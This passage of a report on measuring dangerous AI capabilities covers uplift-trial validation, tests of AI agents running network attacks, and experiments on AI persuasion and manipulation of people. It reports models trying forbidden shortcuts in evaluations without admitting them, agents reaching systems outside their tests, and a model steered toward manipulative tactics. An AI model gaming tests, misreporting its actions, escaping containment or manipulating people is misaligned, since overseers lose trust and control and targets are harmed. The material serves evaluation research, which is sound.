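A high overall similarity can also hide important differences, as the ratings in the example show. The tasks differ by at most 0.2 on the 14 ratings for thinking, knowledge and resources, but by 0.4 to 0.6 on the four ratings for risk. Some difference in risk is necessary because the substitute must be safe. But that difference may affect how much AI helps, for example if the model refuses the riskier task.

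Vaccaro and colleagues give two different standards for a valid substitute. In the main text, the substitute must explain more than 25% of the variation in results on other tasks, a correlation of about 0.5. In the appendix, it needs a correlation of only 0.25, which explains about 6% of the variation. A substitute that met only the lower standard would be a poor basis for judging a particular model.

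### The data a validation would need

The main obstacle is that the method requires measuring uplift on the harmful task, which researchers can't do safely. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest starting with pairs of similar tasks that are both safe. If uplift on one reliably predicts uplift on the other, researchers could extend the result to a harmful task, but they would still have to assume that the same relationship holds there.

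Even the safe part would require about 120 pairs of tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25, or about 30 pairs for a correlation of 0.5. To estimate a separate correlation for each pair, researchers would also have to test several models on both tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues' table of earlier trials has only nine entries, and only five of them include an uplift ratio.

Small trials make it harder to tell whether a safe substitute task predicts the harmful one, because random errors in the measured uplift weaken the measured correlation between tasks. Two tasks could have closely related true effects but appear unrelated if each trial had only ten people per group.

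Researchers could start more modestly, with a single laboratory trial in which participants answer written questions about each step and explain their plan before attempting it. The results would show which written answers predict success with harmless materials. They could also help distinguish participants with a bad plan from those who had a good plan but couldn't carry it out.

### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

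Benchmarks are useful substitutes if their scores predict how much a model helps people. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting this uplift with a regression of the form U = β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ, where U is the predicted uplift, each B is a benchmark score, and each β is the weight given to that score. For biology, the benchmarks might include graduate-level exams and tests of how reliably a model follows instructions.

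Researchers would need benchmark scores and measured uplift for many models to estimate the β values. The uplift trials would have to use the same task, similar participants and the same definition of success. A formula with five benchmarks would need at least five results to determine the β values, and many more to test its predictions.

Adding benchmarks may not help much, because stronger models tend to do better on all of them. Many scores are highly correlated, even across different fields, according to the METR post. When scores rise together, it is hard to tell from a regression which one matters. Benchmarks also lose their predictive value once the leading models reach the maximum score, since later improvements no longer show up.

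Uplift may also rise much faster than benchmark scores. In the earlier example of an 18-step plan, raising an expert's accuracy at each step from 90% to 95% more than doubled the chance of getting every step right. A straight line fitted to the weaker models could greatly underestimate this jump. The cloning task had a similar weakness, because one wrong choice made success impossible.

The METR post proposes running large trials perhaps twice a year to check whether benchmarks still predict uplift. Companies would continue to use benchmarks for the models they release between trials. If a trial showed that a benchmark had understated the danger, a company could strengthen the safeguards on a model it runs itself, but not on one that people had already downloaded.

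At two trials a year, researchers would need several years to collect enough data for even a simple formula, unless each trial produced separate results for several models. According to the METR post, adding another model is straightforward once researchers have recruited the participants. In the Active Site trial, however, participants could switch freely between models, so the trial produced one combined result. Dividing the 77 people in the AI group among three models would have produced three results, each based on only about 26 people.

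## Testing AI agents that carry out an attack themselves

Uplift trials measure how much AI helps a person, but an AI agent can carry out a whole attack itself by choosing each step, running software and reacting to the results. To test such an agent, researchers measure how much of the attack chain it completes without help. They also compare it with skilled people attempting the same task and with the automated tools attackers already have.

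Cybersecurity suits this kind of test because a tester can build a private network, let an agent attack it, and have a program check whether the agent reached its goal. The agent carries out a real attack, but on a substitute target that is usually smaller and less well defended than the networks criminals attack.

### From puzzles to networks

| Kind of test | What the agent gets | What counts as success | What the test usually leaves out |
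|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated puzzle | A small system with a deliberate weakness | Retrieving a hidden piece of text | Linking many steps together |
| Known flaw in real software | The software and a description of the flaw | Making use of the flaw | Finding the flaw |
| Simulated network | A starting point among many computers | Reaching a final goal through a sequence of steps | Defenders who respond |

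Security professionals call the puzzles "capture the flag" challenges because the hidden text is known as the flag. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, grades its puzzles by the experience a person would need to solve them, from a technical background with little security knowledge to more than ten years in the field.

No model could solve an expert-level puzzle before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives later AISI figures of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's two scores differ by 4.4 percentage points, more than the 2.8 points between the two models, so these puzzles could no longer show which model was better.

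Tests built on known flaws use software that people run. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes several, including CyberGym, which contains 1,507 past flaws. An agent scores on CyberGym only if its attack works on the old version of the software and fails on the repaired one, which helps show that the attack used the intended flaw.

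Scores on such tests can be hard to interpret because some tasks have no solution. ExploitGym contains 898 flaws, but its makers estimate that only 60% to 70% of them allow the kind of attack the test requires. An agent that scores 60% may therefore have solved nearly all the solvable tasks. Epoch AI treats 65% as the maximum score when it compares models.

### Thirty-two steps in sequence

AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to test whether agents can link the steps of an attack. The network has about 20 computers, and an agent must complete 32 steps to reach protected data. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses data from the network, groups the steps into nine milestones and credits an agent for partial progress.

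In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the 32-step attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The three complete attacks account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the other seven attempts averaged about 18. An attacker who wants the data at the end may gain nothing from 18 steps, but one who sells access to other criminals might still benefit.

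A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 finished it in three of ten. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a second network, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts. These rates are rough, since three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate of about 11% to 60%.

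As in the earlier example of an 18-step plan, small gains at each step greatly raise the chance of completing them all. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, raising the chance of success at each from 96.3% to 98.4% would double the completion rate from 30% to 60%. In practice, some steps are harder than others, and agents tend to get stuck at particular ones. AISI notes that one can't tell from a stall whether the agent lacked a specific skill or couldn't keep a long plan going.

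Agents also get further when testers let them work longer. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word), and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. Whether an attacker would pay for that much computing depends on the cost per success. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) puts a professional's rate at $60 an hour, so 20 hours of work would cost $1,200. For an agent that succeeds three times in ten to be cheaper than a professional who always succeeds, each attempt would have to cost less than $360.

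### What happens when there are defences

AISI's test networks are easier targets than most real ones. The agent starts with access to the network, nobody tries to stop it, and it isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks, but says it can't tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) included some of the missing obstacles in *AgentCyberRange*. They tested six AI systems on 15 web applications with 110 flaws and on eight simulated company networks with 156 internal computers. Some networks had security software or decoys meant only to expose intruders. The best system, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex software, completed 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks.

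More concrete hints raised those figures to 33.0% and 46.3%. A tester who tells the agent where to look has already done part of the attack, so "without help" needs a precise definition. Success on the web tasks doubled with the hints, which suggests that finding the right place was a serious obstacle, but the system still failed two-thirds of those tasks.

The systems triggered decoys, left warning signs, and often got different results when they repeated a task. Liu and colleagues concluded that the systems were "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers". GPT-5.5 had finished AISI's undefended network in three of ten attempts. Defences are only one possible reason for its low scores here, because the tasks and working limits also differed. Running the same network with its defences on and off would isolate their effect, particularly if testers also recorded how soon a defender could have noticed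 the agent.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) analysed an earlier contest in which attacking agents succeeded less often at each later stage. The 95% range for their success rate was 17% to 43% for getting into a system, 6% to 26% for capturing a flag with an ordinary user's access, and 0.4% to 11% for capturing one that required full control. Defending agents repaired the flaws 54% of the time, but only 24% of the time if the service also had to keep running, and 15% if they also had to prevent every attack. A comparison between attackers and defenders can therefore depend on how success is defined for each side.

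More realistic tests carry the risk that agents will reach systems outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes agents that did so during testing in 2026. Testers must therefore weigh realism against containment.

Testers must also check how an agent succeeded. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested for cheating tried forbidden shortcuts. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists rates of these attempts, from 7.8% of test runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. On a hard task, undetected shortcuts could outnumber real successes. AISI reviews the records of its published tests by hand and knows of no successful shortcut in the results. Asking the models cannot replace this review, because they did not reliably admit what they had done.

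### Agents and professionals on a live network

Lin and colleagues used a real target, a university's computer science network with about 8,000 computers, to avoid the problem of an artificial one. They hired ten security professionals to look for flaws and gave several AI agents the same job. The university had agreed to the test, its IT staff watched for problems, and a researcher could stop an agent at any time.

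ARTEMIS, an agent the researchers built for the study, came second overall. It submitted 11 flaws, nine of them real, while the professionals each found between three and 13 real flaws. Some versions of the agent cost $18 an hour to run. ARTEMIS raised more false alarms than the professionals and struggled with software that needs a mouse and a screen.

The ranking rewards technical difficulty as well as severity, although an attacker would usually prefer an easy way in. ARTEMIS would still have come second by severity alone, but behind a different person. More importantly, all ten professionals found at least one critical flaw. An attacker who could hire any of them did not need an AI agent to get into this network, so the agent's advantages were its lower price and the ease of running many copies.

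The other agents mostly reported the kinds of flaws that an ordinary network scanner detects, and several stopped long before their time was up. Existing software belongs in the comparison because an agent that only repeats a scanner's findings gives an attacker little extra help, even if its reports look impressive.

The study also showed that puzzle scores can miss differences in how well agents perform on a live network. GPT-5 beat five of the ten professionals when it ran inside ARTEMIS, but only two inside Codex. On a standard set of puzzles, ARTEMIS with GPT-5 scored 48.6% and a simpler agent with GPT-5 scored 45.9%, a gap that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the live network, that simpler agent came last. The puzzles did not require the planning and note-taking that let ARTEMIS keep working for hours, so they could not reveal its advantage.

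### The length of task completed half the time

Success rates from different tests are hard to compare, because an agent that scores 50% on easy tasks may score less than 10% on hard ones. METR developed a measure that puts tasks on a common scale by how long a human expert needs to do them. An agent's score, often called its 50% time horizon, is the length of task it completes half the time.

Researchers measure or estimate how long experts take to complete each of many tasks. They then run the agent on the same tasks and fit a curve that shows how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. One simple form is p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β), where p is the success rate, t is the expert's time, H is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. When t equals H, p is 50% for any β.

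Suppose an agent has a horizon of two hours and β is 1:

| Time an expert needs | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

The agent's horizon is two hours at 50% reliability but only 30 minutes at 80%, so a horizon means little without the success rate. An agent with a two-hour horizon may finish in minutes or run for a whole day, because the horizon doesn't measure how long the agent works.

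*AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied METR's method to attack tasks and found that the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a 2026 study by Lyptus Research, which put Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at about three hours. Lyptus estimated that the horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, going from six minutes to three hours would take more than two years. Much of the gap between the studies therefore probably comes from different tasks, time estimates and working limits, which makes the trend within one study more informative than a comparison between the two.

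AISI prefers to measure time horizons at 80% reliability, and by that standard it estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 16 minutes. In November 2025 it estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months, which implies almost threefold growth in a year. By February 2026 it had shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, which implies almost sixfold growth. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

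AISI's puzzles were barely long enough to measure the time horizons of the leading models. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable with those of older models. Without that limit, the leading models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. A horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to a chosen level, so measuring it requires tasks long enough to bring the rate down that far. Longer tasks are expensive to build and to time with experts.

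The time an expert needs for a task is also an imperfect guide to how hard the task is for an agent. AISI points out that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly and easily does others that people find hard. An agent's average time horizon can hide a short step that the agent reliably fails, and one such step can stop an attack.

Test results go out of date quickly at this pace. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reported that none of the 18 models it tested had crossed its early-warning line for cyberattacks. Nine months later, Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step network attack test.

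### Finding the costly steps

Neither a horizon nor a count of completed steps shows which abilities would change attackers' behaviour. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, approach this through costs. Their framework, from Google DeepMind, assumes that the main danger is a sharp fall in the price of work that used to keep most attackers out. It has four steps:

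1. Collect real attack patterns. The researchers analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, together with records of major incidents. They chose seven typical patterns, including phishing and malware, that were common, damaging and likely to benefit from AI.
2. Find the costly steps. They divided an attack into seven stages, from researching the target to achieving the final goal. Timelines of past attacks and estimates from security experts helped to show where attackers spend the most time, effort and knowledge.
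3. Test whether AI makes those steps cheaper. Possible measures include the time saved compared with people or existing tools, the success rate, the skill the attacker still needs, and how easily the AI can repeat the work on other targets.
4. Direct defences there. The results feed into a score for how far AI could lower the cost of each attack, so that defenders can strengthen the stages where attackers stand to save most.

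The researchers compare their set of attack patterns to the basket of goods that statisticians use to track inflation. Both need updating as habits change.

An AI's high score on an easy step may make little difference to the attack as a whole. If a step takes up a share s of an attack's total time, and AI makes that step k times faster, the attacker saves s(1 − 1/k) of the total. Suppose an attack takes 100 hours, of which one step takes 5 hours and another takes 80. An AI that does the 5-hour step ten times faster saves 4.5 hours, while one that only halves the time for the 80-hour step saves 40.

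The same holds for the chance of success. If nine steps each succeed 90% of the time and a tenth succeeds 5% of the time, the whole attack works about 2% of the time. Making one of the nine perfect barely changes that, but raising the tenth to 50% makes the attack work about 19% of the time.

The share of an attacker's time that each step takes depends on the number of targets. Suppose the 80-hour step produces a reusable tool, while the other 20 hours of work, including the 5-hour step, must be repeated for every target. Attacking 100 targets then takes 2,080 hours, of which the 5-hour step accounts for 500. Doing that step ten times faster saves 22% of the total time, compared with 4.5% for a single target. A benchmark score for that step could therefore matter a great deal when assessing the risk from a criminal gang with many targets, even if it hardly matters for a spy with one.

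DeepMind's own test was an early illustration of the framework, and its result is long out of date. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 challenges, including one of the 12 hardest, with a limit of 30 commands per challenge. It succeeded on 40% of the tasks that involved avoiding detection and 6% of those that involved exploiting flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues at DeepMind took this as a sign that testers had paid too little attention to the stages before and after a break-in.

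However, the test mainly measured success rates, which the researchers used to suggest where costs might fall. To measure the savings directly, they would need to time skilled people doing the same tasks with their usual tools. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* also recommends concentrating on bottlenecks, where a small improvement could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

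### Exploiting flaws and finding them

To use an unknown flaw, attackers must find it and then work out how to exploit it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected organisations, it said the model was a leap forward in both tasks. Epoch AI's June review found good evidence of a leap in only one of them.

Epoch AI merged about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index to measure exploitation. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. An early version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI concluded that this partly explained why some sceptics had argued that the two models were equally good. Several of the older benchmarks were also too easy to show a difference between the two models.

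Epoch AI had no suitable benchmark for finding flaws, so it used records from practice. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May, after Mythos Preview's release. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and a sudden, large increase in spending on the search will turn up more flaws even if the tool is unchanged.

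A fair test would give Mythos Preview and an older model the same software and the same budget. The closest available comparison comes from curl, a widely used program that its maintainers had already searched with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than the earlier tools had. The result is not conclusive, because curl is only one program and was unusually well checked, but it fits Epoch AI's view that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws.

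The practical gain from Mythos Preview may be that experts spend less time checking its findings. Several organisations reported few false alarms, partly because a model that can exploit a flaw can confirm that it is real. The model was also better at identifying which flaws were serious. Experts' time may be the main limit when a model can produce more reports than people can read.

Mythos 5, released in June, was only modestly better than Mythos Preview. In the security company Irregular's test of complete attacks, it succeeded in 36.7% of runs, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8.

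### From capability to attacks

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's objection applies to all these tests, because they measure what an agent can do when somebody sets it to work, not whether attackers adopt it or what impact it has. The two researchers cite a case from the history of AI security. A 2013 paper showed that tiny changes to an image could fool a neural network, and more than 7,700 later papers discussed such attacks on image classifiers. Yet they found no documented case of criminals using these sophisticated attacks to cause harm. Real attackers tried simpler tricks, such as wearing a mask.

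Lukošiūtė and Swanda make the same point about costly steps with an example from phishing. An industry group saw phishing attacks drop suddenly in 2023 and attributed this to the closure of a service that gave away website names. If the group was right, free website names had mattered more to criminals than email writing, the skill researchers were testing. Researchers may even have measured the wrong quality in the emails, since Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite an argument that some scammers make their messages implausible on purpose so that only the most gullible people reply.

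AISI's later paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* answers part of the objection by addressing one condition for adoption, access at a reasonable price. In July 2026, the best downloadable model it had tested, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months earlier on puzzles and nearly seven months earlier on simulated networks. A full-length attempt on a network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro.

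Attackers can run open models without safeguards or monitoring. None of those tested matched Mythos Preview, but AISI cautioned that the past delay does not predict when one will. Another open model, Kimi K3, also trailed the leading closed US models when AISI and its American counterpart tested it that month.

Attackers are also more likely to adopt a tool that requires little skill. In RAND's trials, even technically trained participants struggled with harder puzzles when given eight hours and a chatbot from August 2025. According to RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, people without security expertise can now solve all of those puzzles with agents. This evidence still comes from puzzles, but it removes one reason to expect that only experts would benefit.

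The real incidents in the International AI Safety Report 2026 are direct evidence that attackers are using AI. foxphilip's *5 Takes on Mythos* notes that they include partly autonomous attacks by state-level actors, whereas the 2025 edition treated AI cyberattacks as largely hypothetical. The incidents do not show how much more damage the attackers did than they would have done with people and ordinary software.

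The evidence that AI agents can evade defences is mixed at best. AISI's networks had no defences, and the systems that Liu and colleagues tested got past some defences but also set off decoys. Such an agent might hinder an attacker who needs to stay hidden for weeks, but one who attacks thousands of small businesses could accept being caught by most of them.

The part of the objection about impact remains largely unanswered. A simulated attack ends when the agent reaches its goal, so it doesn't measure what a victim would lose or how quickly they would recover. Breaking into a hospital's network could take as many steps as breaking into a hobby club's, even though the attack on the hospital could do much more harm.

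RAND points out that tests of attack alone also omit what defenders do with the same models. Companies can repair the flaws they found with Mythos Preview before an attacker uses them. But Epoch AI expects that if such models were widely available, companies would have to repair flaws much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks. A model that turns a published flaw into a working attack within hours is most dangerous to organisations that take weeks to install the repair, and no score for the model includes that delay.

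## Measuring effects on the people targeted

A test of an attacking agent can end when the agent reaches its goal on a network. Fraud and voter manipulation succeed only if somebody responds, so a test of them has to measure people. If a chatbot promotes a dubious investment fund, for example, researchers could measure four outcomes:

- judged persuasiveness: whether readers rate the sales pitch as convincing
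- changed belief: whether they think better of the fund than they did before
- changed behaviour: whether they put money into it
- lasting change: whether they still favour the fund weeks or months later

Ratings are the easiest to collect, and some of the phishing studies collected nothing else. But a fraudster earns money only if people change their behaviour, and someone trying to swing an election needs the change to last until polling day.

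### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

Persuasion is often harmless, so a test of manipulation needs a definition that distinguishes the two. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by misrepresenting facts. The Google DeepMind researchers separately measured how often a model uses manipulative tactics (propensity) and how often people then change their beliefs or actions (efficacy).

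They ran nine experiments, covering public policy, finance and health in each of three countries. The 10,101 participants included 3,749 people in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. The researchers randomly assigned about a third of them to each condition:

- Explicit steering: Gemini 3 Pro had a hidden goal and instructions to pursue it with manipulative tactics.
- Non-explicit steering: the model had a hidden goal, but its instructions didn't ask for manipulative tactics and told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts.
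- Flip cards: participants used no AI and read six short cards that favoured one side.

Participants gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after reading the cards or exchanging at least five messages with the model. In the finance experiments they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health experiments they chose between two supplements, one more effective and the other with fewer side effects.

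A belief counted as strengthened if it moved at least halfway from its starting point to the extreme, and as flipped if it crossed the midpoint to the side the model or cards favoured. Participants then faced choices that seemed real, such as signing a petition or giving up part of a small bonus. The researchers had invented the charities, funds and supplements. These percentages come from the paper's counts:

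| Outcome | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Flip cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: belief flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: signed a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: belief flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
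| Finance: invested a bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: belief strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: belief flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Health: gave up bonus for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

In the policy experiments, both versions of the AI did significantly better than the cards at changing beliefs and getting signatures, but not at getting donations. In the finance experiments, both changed more beliefs than the cards did and led more people to invest their bonus. Neither had a significant effect on behaviour in the health experiments, where the non-explicit version strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did.

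The model changed people's beliefs more than their actions. In finance, explicit steering raised the share of flipped beliefs by 30 percentage points but the share of people who invested their bonus by only 10. Measuring only beliefs would have made the model look better at changing behavior than it was.

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the AI was most effective in finance, where its odds ratio for strengthening beliefs was 4.76, compared with 1.04 in health. But the explicitly steered model strengthened a larger share of beliefs in health (59%) than in finance (49%). The odds ratios differ so much because the health cards, which participants took for reviews by other users, worked very well and the finance cards worked badly. The researchers acknowledge that stronger cards could explain part of the difference between domains.

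Participants in India differed significantly from those in the US or UK in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, they were more willing to act on health and policy, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. These comparisons combine the AI and card conditions, so they show that people in different countries respond differently to persuasion, but not that the AI's advantage over the cards differs between countries.

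### More tactics, similar results

To measure propensity, the researchers had a language model search the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false urgency and attacks on an out-group. It found at least one in 30.3% of the tested model's replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Yet the two kinds of steering changed beliefs and behaviour about equally often in the policy conversations.

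The instruction to manipulate did seem to help in finance, where the explicitly steered model strengthened more beliefs, and in health, where it flipped more. But the researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so they can't tell whether tactics caused the difference. Participants in the health experiments also rated the explicitly steered model as more knowledgeable and helpful, so they may just have had a better conversation with it.

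Participants were less likely to change their beliefs or behaviour in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change their beliefs in conversations where it attacked an out-group. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting.

The counts are also uncertain. In a validation test, the language model that did the counting judged 95% of the clear examples correctly, but only 57% of a set chosen to be difficult. Efficacy covers every change of mind, including those that followed a fair argument. A developer can learn how often its model uses manipulative tactics by counting them before release, but it needs experiments with people to learn how often those tactics work.

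### How far political opinions move

The largest persuasion experiments concern politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved average agreement by 11.8 points on a 100-point scale, and GPT-4.5 by 10.5. Many people may have moved a little without crossing the middle of the scale, so a 10-point shift doesn't mean that 10% of people changed sides.

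Conversations with a model moved opinions 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message written by the same model. Tests that only show people a finished text would therefore miss part of the effect. After one month, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained.

The most effective instruction was to give plenty of facts and evidence. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. The facts were often wrong. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed this instruction, the share of its claims rated accurate in fact-checking fell from 78% to 62%. But explicitly telling a model to fabricate information produced no significant gain in persuasion, so lying wasn't what made the models persuasive.

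Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which reply would persuade best, and used it to choose among a small open model's drafts. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, as much as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This result may matter most for misuse, because attackers can run open models without safeguards.

Opinions about candidates seem harder to move. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, from the US think tank AEI, describes an experiment with more than 2,000 people on the 2024 presidential election. After about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The effects were larger in similar experiments on elections in Canada and Poland.

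### Human experts, and what was left months later

Comparing people who talk to an AI with people who have no conversation doesn't show whether a campaign would gain by replacing its human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. The AI moved opinions 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, 5.9 points more than professional canvassers and 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and researched them for about eight hours.

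Most of this advantage appears to come from volume. The AI wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. An AI might therefore lose its lead on a channel where short messages work better, although it would still cost less than a debater.

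In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, five to ten months after most of the conversations about political issues. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95% range of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. A claim that AI persuasion "lasts" is correct, but about six-sevenths of the effect had disappeared.

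### Getting people to act

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured behaviour with real petitions. After a conversation of about seven minutes, participants could go to a separate website and sign with their name and email address. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

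The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05. With so few combinations, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.5, so the result doesn't show that belief and behaviour are unrelated. Still, the result makes it risky to identify the most dangerous model by its effect on opinions alone.

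Participants' reports about the conversations were no better at predicting action. The versions of the AI that participants said they learned more from also changed their opinions more (a correlation of 0.87), but they didn't get more signatures (−0.15). Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had, so a manipulator who wants signatures or a crowd may not need to change anyone's mind.

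The comparison with professional canvassers also included a donation test. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised funds for years. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

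### What a field test adds

In all these experiments, people knew they were in a study. Kreps and Kriner's 2020 test with 7,132 US state legislators avoided this problem. As they explain in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, and the researchers trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on these letters to write more. They sent 32,398 emails.

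Legislators' offices answered 17.3% of the emails written by humans and 15.4% of those written by AI, according to Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* (2023). An attacker using AI could get as many replies by sending about 12% more emails. Reply rates were almost identical on gun control and health, but about four percentage points lower for AI emails on policing, reproductive rights and taxes.

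The field test included obstacles that a paid study leaves out. The emails had to get past spam filters and compete with real letters for the attention of busy staff, who had no reason to read them more carefully than usual. The test also exposed a weakness that a rating of text quality might miss. One letter came from an invented constituent named "Rebecca Johnson" who claimed to be a single father. The legislator agreed with the letter but asked about the name and requested a meeting.

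A reply shows only that an office thought the writer worth answering, and the researchers didn't measure whether any legislator's position changed. Five emails per legislator is also too few to look like a campaign. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received 21.7 million comments on internet regulation, and the manipulation was easy to detect because only 6% were unique. A language model can vary the wording, but a sudden surge of letters might still attract attention.

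### From a paid conversation to a real campaign

Inferring harm from the political experiments requires assuming that a campaign could reach people. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) used simulations to include the cost of reaching them, and estimated $48 to $74 per persuaded voter with a chatbot, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The paper judged that chatbots probably weren't yet a substantial threat to democracies, because it was hard to get large numbers of people to talk to them.

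Reaching people has probably become easier since then. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI for text conversations with the public. Hundreds of millions of people also talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, but an outsider can't easily control what those chatbots argue.

The people a campaign reaches must then pay attention. In the comparison with human experts, participants earned about £12 an hour and spent a median of 14 minutes on a conversation about a political issue. Some evidence suggests that pay wasn't the only reason people stayed. Participants in the 2025 experiments could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, but continued for seven on average. However, they had already signed up for a study, unlike a voter who gets an unexpected message while busy with something else.

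Real audiences also hear from the other side. Participants heard one persuader and answered the questions immediately, but outside the study an opposing campaign might reply the next day, perhaps with its own chatbot. The fall from 12.9 points to 1.9 shows roughly how much of the effect remains after months of ordinary life, but those participants may not have met an organised reply.

Nobody in the experiments tried to stop the AI. A platform could close the accounts behind a campaign, and in Musser's cost model, frequent closures can eliminate the savings from using a language model. Labeling messages as AI-generated may not help much, since earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that such labels didn't make messages less persuasive.

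Finally, the aim has to be harmful. Giving 21 pence to a famous charity harms nobody, and people may be much more suspicious of a fund they have never heard of. But a fraudster can make false promises that researchers would not allow. The donation test is therefore a substitute task that could overestimate or underestimate success at fraud.

### Small effects on many people

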